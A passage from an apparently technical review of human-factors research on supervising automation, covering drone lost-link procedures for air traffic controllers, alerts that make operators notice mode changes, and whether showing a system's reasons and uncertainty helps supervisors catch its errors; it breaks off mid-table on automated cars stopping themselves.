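If controllers don't know where a drone will go, they can keep other aircraft further away. Dean and colleagues heard in interviews that a prudent controller would probably do so, and tried to estimate the effect with a MITRE program that simulates a controller's decisions. They set the minimum distance at 5 nautical miles to the side and 2,000 feet vertically for a drone with a known route, and at 15 nautical miles and 4,000 feet for an unpredictable one. If the protected space is a cylinder, the larger one covers nine times the area and has eighteen times the volume.

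The students then arranged for the drone and three other aircraft to converge at 35,000 feet. The program could keep them apart with the smaller distances but not with the larger ones. This shows how uncertainty about one aircraft can make crowded airspace unmanageable, though the students chose both the distances and the conflict.

Their attempt to measure workload was less successful. They expected the simulated controller to issue more instructions when the drone could not respond, but it issued the most when the drone was fully controllable. The program spreads small detours over many aircraft to keep them all moving forward, while a human controller would usually move as few as possible.

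It is also uncertain whether controllers add this much space. In the experiment by Fern and colleagues, controllers mostly agreed that they had given the drone the same buffer as a crewed aircraft (average rating 4.16 out of 5). But they had heard from the drone's pilot and knew the airspace well, so they may have had little reason to add extra space.

### A worked example

The FAA results can be used to check whether a proposed procedure gives the controller enough time. Suppose a drone's code changes to 7400 at 14:00 and the controller receives the route at 14:02, as the FAA researchers recommend. Suppose also that the controller completes the amendment in the average time, and that this average would be the same with a T1 of two minutes.

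| Delivery | Amendment complete | If the drone turns at 14:04 | If the drone turns at 14:06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 14:05:48 | 108 s too late | 12 s to spare |
| Paper | 14:03:50 | 10 s to spare | 130 s to spare |
| Automation | 14:03:03 | 57 s to spare | 177 s to spare |

With voice delivery, even a four-minute T2 leaves the average controller only 12 seconds to spare, and many would take longer than average. A controller who needed seven minutes would finish at 14:09. If a jet drone flying at 330 knots, the cruising speed of the faster drone in the FAA study, waited until then to turn, it would have covered almost 50 nautical miles since the code appeared. Some of that distance might be in another controller's sector, and that controller would need the route too.

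Automation leaves more time, but the controller has to notice the "T". According to the curve Dean and colleagues fitted, about one controller in ten would still not have noticed the code itself at 14:02. A telephone call would alert that controller, but a silent marker might also go unnoticed.

### Routes that controllers already know

A controller who knows the route before the link fails doesn't have to wait to be told it. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, tested this idea in terminal airspace, the area around airports where aircraft climb and descend. They added the lost-link routes as notes to the published departure, arrival and approach procedures that crewed aircraft already follow.

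For example, a drone that lost its link after take-off would continue along its departure route to a named point, fly to another named point on an arrival route and land from there. A controller who sees code 7400 knows that the note now applies. In the en route study's terms, this reduces T1 to the time the controller needs to notice the code and remember or look up the procedure.

Five pairs of controllers tested these procedures in simplified airspace around Oakland and Hayward, California. They came from nine facilities and had a median of ten years' experience, but none had worked with drones before. The drone's pilot could still talk to the controllers in every run. The controllers rated the procedures effective, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that published routes are a workable way to tell controllers what a drone will do.

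The study cannot show how much the published routes helped, because no run included the same failure without a published route. It does allow a comparison between different routes.

Some drones that lost their link on departure made one holding turn before joining the arrivals, to give controllers more time. There were five losses of separation with the holding turn, one of which involved a drone, and eight without it, three of which involved a drone. These numbers are too small for a statistical test. Controllers did not report less time pressure with the holding turn. They rated it at 6.0 with the turn and 5.7 without it, a difference well within chance.

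The clearest result came from a route that was known but no longer suitable. A drone had filed an arrival based on the forecast wind. After it lost its link, the wind changed and the airport reversed its direction of traffic, but the drone still flew the arrival stored on board, towards the departing aircraft. An average of 19.9 aircraft took off in these runs, compared with 26.6 when a drone continued along a suitable arrival. The controllers probably held back departures to keep the runway clear. They also rated overall safety lower, at 7.1 against 9.0.

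By contrast, the drone that continued along its suitable arrival caused so little trouble that the departure controllers apparently did not regard it as a lost link. When the researchers asked the controllers how well they had resolved the problem, they rated themselves low, probably because there was nothing to resolve.

In earlier discussions, controllers told FAA researchers that knowing the procedure mattered more to them than which procedure it was. The reversed arrival shows the limits of that view, because about a quarter fewer aircraft took off even though everyone could predict what the drone would do.

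Published routes also become harder to use when several drones lose their links at once. In runs where one arriving and one departing drone lost their links at overlapping times, five losses of separation involved a drone, compared with two in each of the other lost-link arrival conditions, though these numbers are again small. Thompson and colleagues suggest that airports may need different lost-link procedures to suit their layout and traffic, but each airport should use its own consistently.

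Like any plan shared in advance, a published route helps only if the aircraft holds the same version as the controller and follows it.

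## Which alerts make operators notice that the system has changed mode?

Knowing the lost-link plan doesn't help a controller who misses code 7400, or a remote pilot who doesn't notice that the aircraft has changed mode. In one simulator experiment, pilots noticed nearly every unexpected mode change when a device on their wrist vibrated, but only 83 per cent when they relied on the display. Sounds, spoken messages and larger visual alerts have also improved performance. However, one alert can mask another, and operators may stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong.

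### Why operators miss changes they did not command

Pilots who press a button to change mode know when to check the display and what it should show, but nothing prompts them to look if the automation changes mode by itself. In studies in the 1990s, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that airline pilots often failed to notice such changes. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* lists three sources of mode changes that pilots don't command: links between parts of the automation, sensor readings, and instructions that the designers wrote into the software. A lost-link procedure combines the last two.

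On airliners, short labels on the main flight display show the active modes, and a green box briefly appears around a label that has just changed. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a report by Boeing researchers, who found that 30 to 40 per cent of these mode changes still go undetected. They also reported that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes.

Sarter argues that pilots can read only one label at a time because they have to look directly at it, and they are also busy flying, navigating and talking to air traffic control. Adding another label gives them one more place to look, but doesn't prompt them to look there when the mode changes.

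Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) combined 35 studies of how pilots respond to events. How often pilots missed an event depended strongly on whether they expected it, where it appeared and what kind of display they were using. The researchers also modelled miss rates using how noticeable an event is, how expected it is and how far it is from where the pilot is looking. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the data, accounting for about half of the variation. A small label that changes without a command while the pilot is watching something else is hard to notice, unexpected and away from where the pilot is looking.

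### Vibration and peripheral vision

Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested whether touch could alert pilots whose eyes were busy. The 21 participants were flight instructors who averaged more than 600 flight hours, according to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). Each flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner while watching for other aircraft and for mode changes introduced by the experimenters. A third had only the standard visual display, a third wore a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both.

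Pilots in both vibration groups noticed nearly all the changes. They responded to one type of event in about two seconds, compared with five for pilots who had only the display. For most other types of event, they were about one second faster. The advantage was largest when the pilots were busiest, and the vibrations did not interfere with their other visual tasks.

Operators sometimes missed a vibration alert when the arm wearing the device was busy, for instance moving the controls. Vibration from the aircraft could also mask the alert, though this should be less of a problem for a remote pilot in a building.

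Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tried to catch pilots' attention through peripheral vision, which is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. They compared the standard mode display with a more noticeable version and with a strip across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster with either new display, but they still missed a considerable number under heavy workload. In a follow-up study described by Sarter, detection fell significantly when the cue appeared against a moving background of similar colours. Modern cockpit displays and control stations with a live video feed often have such backgrounds.

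Both experiments probably overstate how well the alerts would work during a real contingency procedure. The pilots knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task, and they encountered many changes in a short time, whereas a remote pilot may go months without a lost link. The results also apply only when the operator's equipment receives notice of the change, which would not happen if telemetry had failed.

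### Continuous sound for several drones

Operators can hear an alert wherever they are looking. In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Donmez, Cummings and Graham compared short beeps with continuous sounds that varied with the state of the drones. The 39 participants were US military personnel, but none were drone operators. Each supervised one simulated drone in one run and four in another. They had to correct drones that drifted off course, deal with drones that were going to reach their targets late, and listen for the word "push" in radio traffic.

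Some participants heard a single beep when a drone left its planned course. Others heard a continuous noise, like the wind in an open-topped car, that grew louder as the drone drifted further. The wind sound led to corrections 1.9 seconds (19 per cent) sooner, which implies average reaction times of about eight seconds instead of ten.

Part of that gain may have come from earlier warning, because the wind sound began to change before the drone had fully left its course. The beep was also a weak alternative, since it lasted about eight milliseconds and two thirds of the people who heard beeps said the sounds were hard to distinguish from background noise. However, Donmez and colleagues modelled the beeps on those in a real US Army control station, so the comparison is relevant to existing equipment.

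For late arrivals, the continuous sound was a chord that changed as soon as the computer predicted that a drone would be late. It had no measurable benefit over a beep. Donmez and colleagues suggest this was because the chord changed in a single step, so it could not help participants anticipate the problem. A mode change also happens in a single step, while a radio signal weakens gradually. Continuous sound may therefore be better for warning that a lost-link procedure is approaching than for announcing that it has begun, though the experiment tested neither use.

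The wind sound also made other alerts less effective. Participants responded to late arrivals most slowly when the wind sound signalled course deviations and a beep signalled lateness, possibly because the wind sound masked the beep. With four drones, but not with one, participants who had the wind sound took longer to deal with late arrivals than those who had beeps for course deviations.

None of the sounds indicated which drone was affected, so participants had to search for it on the screen. If a fault at the control station cut the links to all four drones, a shared alarm would sound the same as if only one link had been lost, and the operator might stop looking after finding the first affected drone.

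### Speech and larger alerts for uncrewed boats

*Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Navy control display for uncrewed boats. Six sailors made numerous errors in an early evaluation. The researchers judged the risk of mode errors to be high because the boats had several control modes and the display gave too little visual or auditory feedback about which one was active.

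They then redesigned the display in stages and tested it in a simulator with 32 sailors, each of whom used only one version. In the first redesign, a small icon marked each alarm. In the second, the alert flashed and filled a whole section of the window, and a synthetic voice read out messages such as "USV One, high engine temperature" (a USV is an unmanned surface vehicle). Each boat had its own voice, one male and one female, so the operator could tell which boat had the problem. The voices also announced changes of driving mode.

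| Version, with two boats to control | Sailors | Correct responses to system alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original display | 6 | 33% or 38% |
| First redesign | 8 | 63% or 66% |
| Second redesign, with speech and larger alerts | 10 | 95% |

Osga and colleagues give two slightly different figures for each of the first two versions, but the improvement is large either way. They attribute the last increase mainly to the spoken messages, but the test cannot confirm this because the larger flashing alerts were added at the same time. They also counted each task as a separate result in their statistics, although several came from the same sailor, which makes the findings look more certain than they are.

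The alerts could not help with hazards that the boat's sensors had missed. Even with the second redesign, sailors correctly handled only half of the difficult collision problems, in which no sensor, including radar, gave a warning. They correctly handled all the collision problems in which sensor information was available alongside the video.

The researchers also removed some of the causes of mode confusion. In the first redesign, moving the joystick put a boat under manual control, and the boat stayed in that mode after the sailor let go. In the second, the boat returned to its previous mode when the sailor released the joystick, unless the sailor had deliberately selected manual control. With this change, an operator who briefly steers around an obstacle has one fewer mode change to remember.

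Spoken alerts have a disadvantage when a remote pilot is already on the telephone to a controller. Sarter describes an experiment by Latorella in which people took longer to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one. The Watchkeeper crew were also dealing with several voices at once when they missed a silent caption announcing an automatic abort.

### Video that competes with the status display

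In the second redesign, Osga and colleagues let operators hide the distracting rear camera view, which showed the boat's moving wake. Sailors sometimes left another, movable camera pointing to one side and later assumed it was facing forwards. The researchers added a heading indicator and let operators return the camera to its home position by pressing the joystick.

Detailed images can also make it harder to see changes on instruments drawn over them. In *Now you see it, now you don't*, pilots searched for changes on pictures of a conventional flight display and of one with realistic terrain behind the instruments. They were typically seven seconds slower with the terrain and made more errors. The experiment used still images designed for the test, so the delay could be different in flight. Still, it suggests that operators may miss a change in a mode label placed over the video, even when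 they are watching the video.

### How a sensitive alert can be wrong most of the time

An alert that repeats the autopilot's report of its mode will rarely be wrong about that mode. False alarms are more of a problem when software has to infer the change. Suppose a control station compares a drone's movement with its plan once a minute and raises an alert if the drone seems to have begun an unplanned manoeuvre. In 10,000 checks, the drone actually begins one ten times. The software detects 99 per cent of these manoeuvres, but also raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other checks, perhaps because of gusts or poor position data.

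The chance that an alert is real is:

P(real | alert) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of checks with a real event, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The software raises about 10 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so fewer than one alert in twenty is real. Over the 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of flying, there is a false alarm roughly every 50 minutes.

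| Design | Real events detected | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 9.9 | 200 | 4.7% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Alert only after two positive checks in a row | 9.8 | 4 | 71% |

Better detection makes almost no difference, because nearly all the errors come from the 9,990 checks in which nothing was wrong. Requiring two positive checks works much better, but delays the alert by a minute. The figure of 71 per cent is also correct only if errors in successive checks are independent, and a faulty position sensor could easily cause two false readings in a row.

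Operators have good reason to ignore an alert that often gives false alarms, but they will also miss real events. If they act on only half of the original software's alerts, they will catch about five of the ten real manoeuvres. They would catch eight with software that detected only eight of the ten but had so few false alarms that they always responded. Osga and colleagues expected similar trouble from simple timed reminders to check each boat, because they thought operators would get annoyed and find ways around them.

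Some correct alerts are not worth interrupting the operator for, such as one for a radio link that returns after two seconds. One option is to grade alerts by how certain the failure is. Sarter reports that, under high workload, displays that label a failure as possible, probable or certain are better than an on-off alarm at helping operators decide whether to interrupt their task. In the example, the first positive check could produce a quiet "possible" message, and the second could trigger the vibration or sound.

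### Noticing a change and knowing what follows

Most of these experiments measured whether people noticed an event or responded to it as trained. Neither measure shows that they knew what the vehicle would do next.

| Study | What participants had to do | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sklar and Sarter | Detect a mode change and identify which of two types it was | Noticing, with simple identification |
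| Nikolic and Sarter | The same, using colours instead of vibrations | Noticing, with simple identification |
| Donmez and colleagues | Correct a drone's course or deal with a late arrival | Noticing, plus a trained response |
| Osga and colleagues | Take the correct action after an alarm or other event | Noticing and choosing a response, scored together |

An alert can carry a little information about the mode change as well as attract attention. Sklar and Sarter used a vibration on the inner wrist for one type of mode change and on the outer wrist for the other. According to Sarter, pilots misidentified only 7 of 168 changes, and in the peripheral-vision experiment they misidentified 1 of 576. Vibrations at two wrist positions could distinguish "waiting" from "returning" for a drone operator. A procedure with six or seven branches would need more signals, and the operator would have to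 remember some that are rarely used.

A spoken message can name the action directly. *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2021) describes three experiments in a traffic control simulator and reports that voice messages from the automation could improve people's performance and decisions. But participants scored unusually low on a standard test of situation awareness, which asks people about the situation they are managing.

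Bogg concludes that the test may be at fault and that decisions are a better measure. Alternatively, people may have made good decisions by following good advice, without building a picture of the situation that they could describe. That would work until the advice was wrong or the link carrying it failed. Bogg also found that a human voice encouraged people to accept the automation's recommendations, and that including the reasons for them helped keep people from trusting the automation too much.

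Airline pilots can misunderstand a mode even when they can see its label. Boeing researchers quoted by AeroSafety World found that some pilots wrongly believed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. A pilot with that belief could notice every mode change and still expect the aircraft to level off at the wrong altitude.

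## Does showing a system's plans and reasons help its supervisor?

A pilot who misunderstands what a mode does needs an explanation, because a more noticeable mode label won't correct the misunderstanding. Experiments suggest that explanations can also help people catch a system's mistakes. In a convoy-routing experiment with 60 participants, people accepted 54 per cent of a software agent's wrong recommendations when it gave no reason, and 19 per cent when it gave one. But when it gave both a reason and the age of the information, they accepted 44 per cent. Most of the experiments concern advice that an operator can accept or reject, whereas a drone that has lost its link turns for home without needing the operator's approval.

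### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model behind much of this research. The researchers, mainly at the US Army Research Laboratory, wanted soldiers to understand the robots and planning software they supervise. Their model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person should know, to list what an interface should show.

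The survey drone from the earlier example could send the following message as it turns for its rally point.

| Level | What the interface shows | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Command link lost. Flying to rally point B at 3,000 feet." |
| 2 | Reasons for the action, and the constraints considered | "No commands received for three minutes. Direct route home crosses high ground." |
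| 3 | Predicted results, chances of success and uncertainty | "Arrives 14:09, give or take 20 seconds. Leaves for home 14:19. Link likely to return near B." |

Intent information, as defined earlier, therefore falls under two levels. The plan to fly to B belongs to level 1, and the predicted arrival time belongs to level 3.

In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues don't require an interface to show all three. They suggest that the action and its predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. An air traffic controller could use the first and third lines of the drone's message without the second, which gives the reason. The pilot has more use for the reason, because a pilot who knows about the high ground won't try to send the aircraft straight home when the link returns.

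Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, though they thought ready-made predictions would save some mental calculation. They did not expect it always to increase trust, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They aimed for calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

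| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| System is wrong | Misuse | Proper disuse |

(An operator can also override a wrong action with another wrong action, which they class as an error.)

Under this scheme, the Watchkeeper crew's engine cut was disuse, because the automatic go-around would have saved the aircraft. The Predator crew's reliance on a climb without an engine was misuse. These labels describe the outcome better than the cause. Chen and colleagues attribute disuse to a lack of trust, but the Watchkeeper crew had not noticed the go-around, so it had no opinion about whether to trust it.

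### A reason helped, but its age did not

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the second level in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed and two uncrewed vehicles while watching camera pictures for threats and answering a commander's questions. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour six times in each of three half-hour missions. Two of the six recommendations in each mission were wrong. Participants could recognise these from messages in which the commander said whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared.

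One group of 20 saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog. A third saw the reason and how many hours old the report was.

| Message | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 2 of 20 |
| With a reason | 1.14 | 9 of 20 |
| With a reason and the age of the report | 2.65 | 6 of 20 |

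The reason probably helped because participants could check it against something else they knew. New messages arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants who saw only "change route" had to work out which message mattered, while those who saw "dense fog" could check whether the commander had said that the fog had cleared.

The third group's results are harder to explain. They fit Wright and colleagues' prediction that more detail would eventually overwhelm people. But the extra detail was only a few words long, so ambiguity seems a better explanation than overload. Participants may not have known whether a four-hour-old fog report was still recent enough to act on. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the third message was both longer and more ambiguous than the second.

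A lost-link display could easily have the same problem. "Position 40 seconds old" leaves the pilot to decide whether 40 seconds matters. For an aircraft flying at 120 knots, the display could instead state that the aircraft may be 1.3 nautical miles from the position shown.

In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about hazards on the alternative route. Showing the system's reasons then had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation may therefore be most useful to an operator who has enough information to check it but too little to judge the action without it.

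### Adding uncertainty to the reasons

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) found that uncertainty information helped people plan missions for several uncrewed vehicles, even when they already had an agent's reasons for recommending a plan. The agent offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. In three of every eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan because it had not accounted for outside information such as the commander's intentions.

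*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, gives the acceptance and rejection rates. The rates below for the simplest display come from subtracting the improvements Bhaskara reports.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
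| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the agent's reasons improved both rates, while showing its uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad plans. The uncertainty messages were specific, such as one saying that the agent could not predict how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This was easier to use than the age of a report because it showed which part of the plan might be wrong.

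These rates also show why the benefit depends on how reliable the system is. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, h the share of right ones the operator accepts, and c the share of wrong ones the operator rejects, then:

share of correct decisions = p × h + (1 − p) × c

In this experiment p was 0.625, so the three displays give about 68, 80 and 86 per cent correct decisions. Accepting every recommendation would have given 62.5 per cent, a few points below even the simplest display.

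If the agent is right 99 times out of 100, an operator with the best rates in the table would decide correctly 89 per cent of the time, while one who accepted everything would be right 99 per cent of the time. With those rates, checking produces more correct decisions than blind acceptance only when the agent's accuracy, p, is below c / (c + 1 − h), or about 88 per cent.

In practice, people would probably accept more recommendations from a more reliable agent, so the rates would change. The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly accepting an action were twenty times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, checking would be worthwhile up to a reliability of about 99.3 per cent. A designer applying these results to a contingency procedure therefore needs to know how often the procedure is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

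### What reviews of the experiments found

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including those by Mercado and Wright and their colleagues. Not every study measured every outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting and rejecting advice correctly | 3 | Reasons generally helped, but further information did not do so reliably |
| Response time | 3 | No difference in two studies, longer in one experiment of the third |
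| Workload | 3 | No difference |
| Situation awareness | 1 | Predicted outcomes helped, but adding uncertainty removed the clear advantage |
| Trust | 3 | Inconsistent |

The workload results contradict the prediction by Chen and colleagues that extra information would make the job harder. They also suggest that a display can be both informative and manageable. However, these experiments were small and could have missed a real difference. Wright and colleagues calculated that with 60 participants they had an 83 per cent chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

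The definition of a highly transparent display varied across the five studies. Some added predictions to the reasons, some added uncertainty, and one added the age of a report. Bhaskara concludes that it was still unclear how much information operators should get, and which kind. The studies were also not fully independent, since Chen co-authored at least three of them.

A later, larger review reached a similar but more optimistic conclusion. Koen van de Merwe, who studies how ship's officers supervise automation, reviewed 17 peer-reviewed articles for his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. In his 2023 slides for DNV, a company that certifies ships, he describes a promising effect on performance "without the cost of added mental workload". He limits this conclusion to people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, and then asks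 whether it also applies to systems that steer ships away from collisions.

### Ship's officers and automatic collision avoidance

Ships are a good place to look for an answer, because an officer may have several minutes to assess an automatic manoeuvre. Van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need when avoiding a collision, then developed a display in workshops with five. His slides divide the system's work into four stages, each with its own information:

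- condition detection: the objects the system has detected
- condition analysis: the risk it assigns to them
- action planning: the manoeuvre it plans
- action control: how it is carrying out the manoeuvre

This division can help an officer locate a fault. Suppose a ship continues towards a fishing boat. If the boat is missing from the detected objects, the sensors have probably failed to detect it. If it is listed but marked as low risk, the fault is more likely to be in the analysis. If the display shows a high risk and a planned turn, the officer can wait for the turn and intervene if it does not begin. The officer could not tell these three cases apart if the display showed only "maintaining course".

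In the main experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators were more experienced than the volunteers in the convoy study, who were mostly recruited through a university and had an average age of 21. Interpreting this information is also closer to supervising a contingency than choosing between two plans is, because the navigator has to understand what the system is doing before deciding whether to intervene.

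*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that added layers of information to a collision-avoidance display. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. But the added layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the paper reports a tendency towards passive decision-making. People may like a display that predicts what will happen partly because it saves them from predicting it themselves, which is useful only while the predictions are right.

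In a smaller simulator experiment, Madsen et al. showed seven participants a suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line on an electronic chart. Madsen et al. chose the chart because navigators already know it and it lacks the clutter and noise of a radar screen. But the line by itself shows only where the ship should go, so a navigator who disagrees with it still has to find out which vessel or hazard it is meant to avoid.

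In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a thesis on uncrewed ships, Lynch (2025) points out that operators ashore lose the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on what the system tells them. Lynch used interviews to develop design and training principles, including some for helping operators form accurate expectations of the automation and for handling faults and recovering the vessel. Because these operators can't look out of a bridge window, an explanation may be the only evidence they have. This makes a correct explanation more valuable, but it also makes it harder for them to check whether an explanation is wrong.

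### Can explanations create misplaced trust?

Critics of explanations argue that a plausible reason can make people trust a system more without improving their decisions. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues that partly supports this concern. Feedback on a system's performance tended to increase the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match their reports. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence how people use a system instead of how much they say they trust it.

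The convoy experiment contains evidence on both sides. According to Bhaskara's review, participants who received only a reason had the lowest trust scores and accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, so in that comparison an explanation made people more accurate without making them more trusting. Participants who also saw the age of the report had the highest trust scores and accepted more wrong recommendations than those given only a reason, which is the pattern critics fear.

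Of the 20 people who received a reason, 11 still accepted at least one wrong recommendation. They took an average of 6.1 seconds over these decisions, compared with 8.0 seconds in the group that received no reason. Wright and colleagues suggest that the faster decisions could reflect less deliberation. Some people may have used the reason to check the advice while others relied on the reason instead of checking, but 11 people are too few to establish this.

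In the planning experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust in the agent's decisions rose along with accuracy. Participants rejected more wrong plans when the display included uncertainty, so their higher trust did not lead them to accept plans blindly. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty to an interface did not increase trust further. In Bogg's experiments with spoken advice, described earlier, including reasons helped prevent excessive trust.

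These results are good evidence against the claim that explanations generally make people gullible, but they are less reassuring about cases where the explanation itself is wrong. In the planning experiment, the agent's recommendation could be wrong, but the information supporting it was always accurate, so participants could learn to rely on the reasons while questioning the conclusion. During a real failure, one faulty sensor can corrupt both the reasons and the conclusion. On SOHO, for example, the reading from a stopped gyroscope gave controllers a convincing reason for the wrong decision.

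A very reliable system creates a related difficulty, because its advice is nearly always correct and operators get little practice at spotting errors. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) studied this with a nautical decision aid that was highly reliable but imperfect. They sometimes paired its recommendation with a single measure of confidence, based on the actual difficulty of the situation. In principle, operators can use such a measure to decide when a check is most worthwhile. In real use, the system would have to detect for itself when it is likely to be wrong, and it may remain confident after a sensor fails.

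### One supervisor, many vehicles

Explanations take longer to read when several vehicles need attention at once. The drone's three-level message above is 40 words long, so reading it at four words a second takes ten seconds. Suppose a fault at the control station cuts the command links to ten drones, and each will turn for its rally point after 60 seconds.

| Message for each drone | Time to read all ten |
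|---|---|
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 100 s |
| Levels 1 and 3 | 70 s |
| Level 1 only | 28 s |

Even if the messages left out the reasons, the drones would turn before the operator had finished reading. One combined message would work better: "Control station fault. All ten drones fly to their rally points at 14:03." It takes about three seconds to read and gives the common cause, which ten messages might obscure. The operator could then open the full explanation for any one drone. The message should name exceptions, such as a drone that has no valid rally point and will land instead.

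RoboLeader was designed to combine information in a similar way, by giving the operator one agent to deal with instead of several robots. Wright and colleagues review earlier experiments in which this arrangement could reduce perceived workload, but the results for performance were mixed. In one experiment, missions finished sooner but participants were no better at finding targets. In another, giving the agent more autonomy did not always improve performance and sometimes made it worse. An operator who deals with a single agent has fewer things to watch but less direct contact with the robots, and may not notice when one of them behaves differently from the rest.

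Israelsen and Ahmed discuss a more general objection, that explaining every decision defeats the purpose of delegating the work. Drawing on the researcher Christopher Miller, they reply that a supervisor mainly needs to know whether the system can do the task within its given goals and limits, and that how it does so matters less. If ten drones are returning, for example, the operator needs to know that each route clears the terrain and each battery will last, and can learn later how the algorithm planned the routes.

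How much a message should be shortened probably depends on the number of vehicles. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the number of agents and their transparency in the same project, *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*. This is sensible because a display that easily passes a test with one vehicle could still fail with ten.

### From advice to a procedure already under way

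The most obvious difference between these experiments and a lost link is time pressure. In the convoy study, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, and the simulation then paused until they decided. The Watchkeeper pilots had about six seconds for the whole emergency, and their aircraft kept moving. Chen and colleagues suggested leaving out the reasons when time is short, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested that suggestion, or whether time pressure would cancel the benefits of transparency.

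Operators in the convoy and planning experiments also had information that the agent had missed or misjudged. A remote pilot may have such information too, for instance after hearing that the drone's planned landing site is blocked. But if the pilot has lost telemetry, the aircraft's system has far more information about the aircraft's condition than the pilot does. The pilot then has little to check an explanation against, and may be unable to act on any doubts.

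The simulated agents also made far more errors than operators would tolerate in a real recovery procedure. The agent was wrong a third of the time in one study and three eighths of the time in the other, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Three of the 76 people recruited for the convoy study still fell asleep during their session, and the researchers excluded them from the results. A supervisor who has watched a ship sail safely for months could be less prepared for a fault than the remaining participants were.

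An experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, included in Bhaskara's review, comes closer to a contingency. Participants monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. When the robot met an obstacle, it reacted without waiting for approval, and the researchers paused the simulation to ask participants what it was doing, why, and what would result. People who saw the robot's predicted outcomes as well as its reasons understood its behaviour and anticipated the results better than people who saw only the reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores did not differ reliably from those with the simpler displays.

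This supports showing predictions to someone who is watching a system act, but the participants did not have to take over or warn anyone. A more direct test of a lost-link display would start the procedure without warning and keep the simulation running. It would sometimes show a stale plan or a wrong reason, and measure whether operators could predict the aircraft's next turn in time to tell a controller.

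## What do people need to be told when an automated car stops itself?

An automated car that cannot continue its trip may give the person inside only a few seconds' notice before it stops. In a driving-simulator experiment with 56 people, the car announced its manoeuvre aloud and could complete it safely without help, but 36 people intervened at least once, and four of the interventions ended in a collision. In two thirds of the reasons they gave for intervening, people disagreed with the manoeuvre itself, so a clearer announcement might not have changed their minds.

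### Three ways to stop

A car can stop in its lane, pull over, or keep going until it reaches a safer place. All three can end in a minimal risk condition, which a car can reach in a live traffic lane or on the hard shoulder. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, suggests that a car approaching a foreseeable limit, such as roadworks, could stop on a stretch with a hard shoulder, even if that means stopping sooner than it has to.

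Each option leaves people with different questions.

| Option | Person in the driver's seat | Passenger | Remote operator | Police officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Should I steer round the obstacle myself? | Is it safe to get out? | Is anything about to hit the car from behind? | Will it move if I walk in front of it? |
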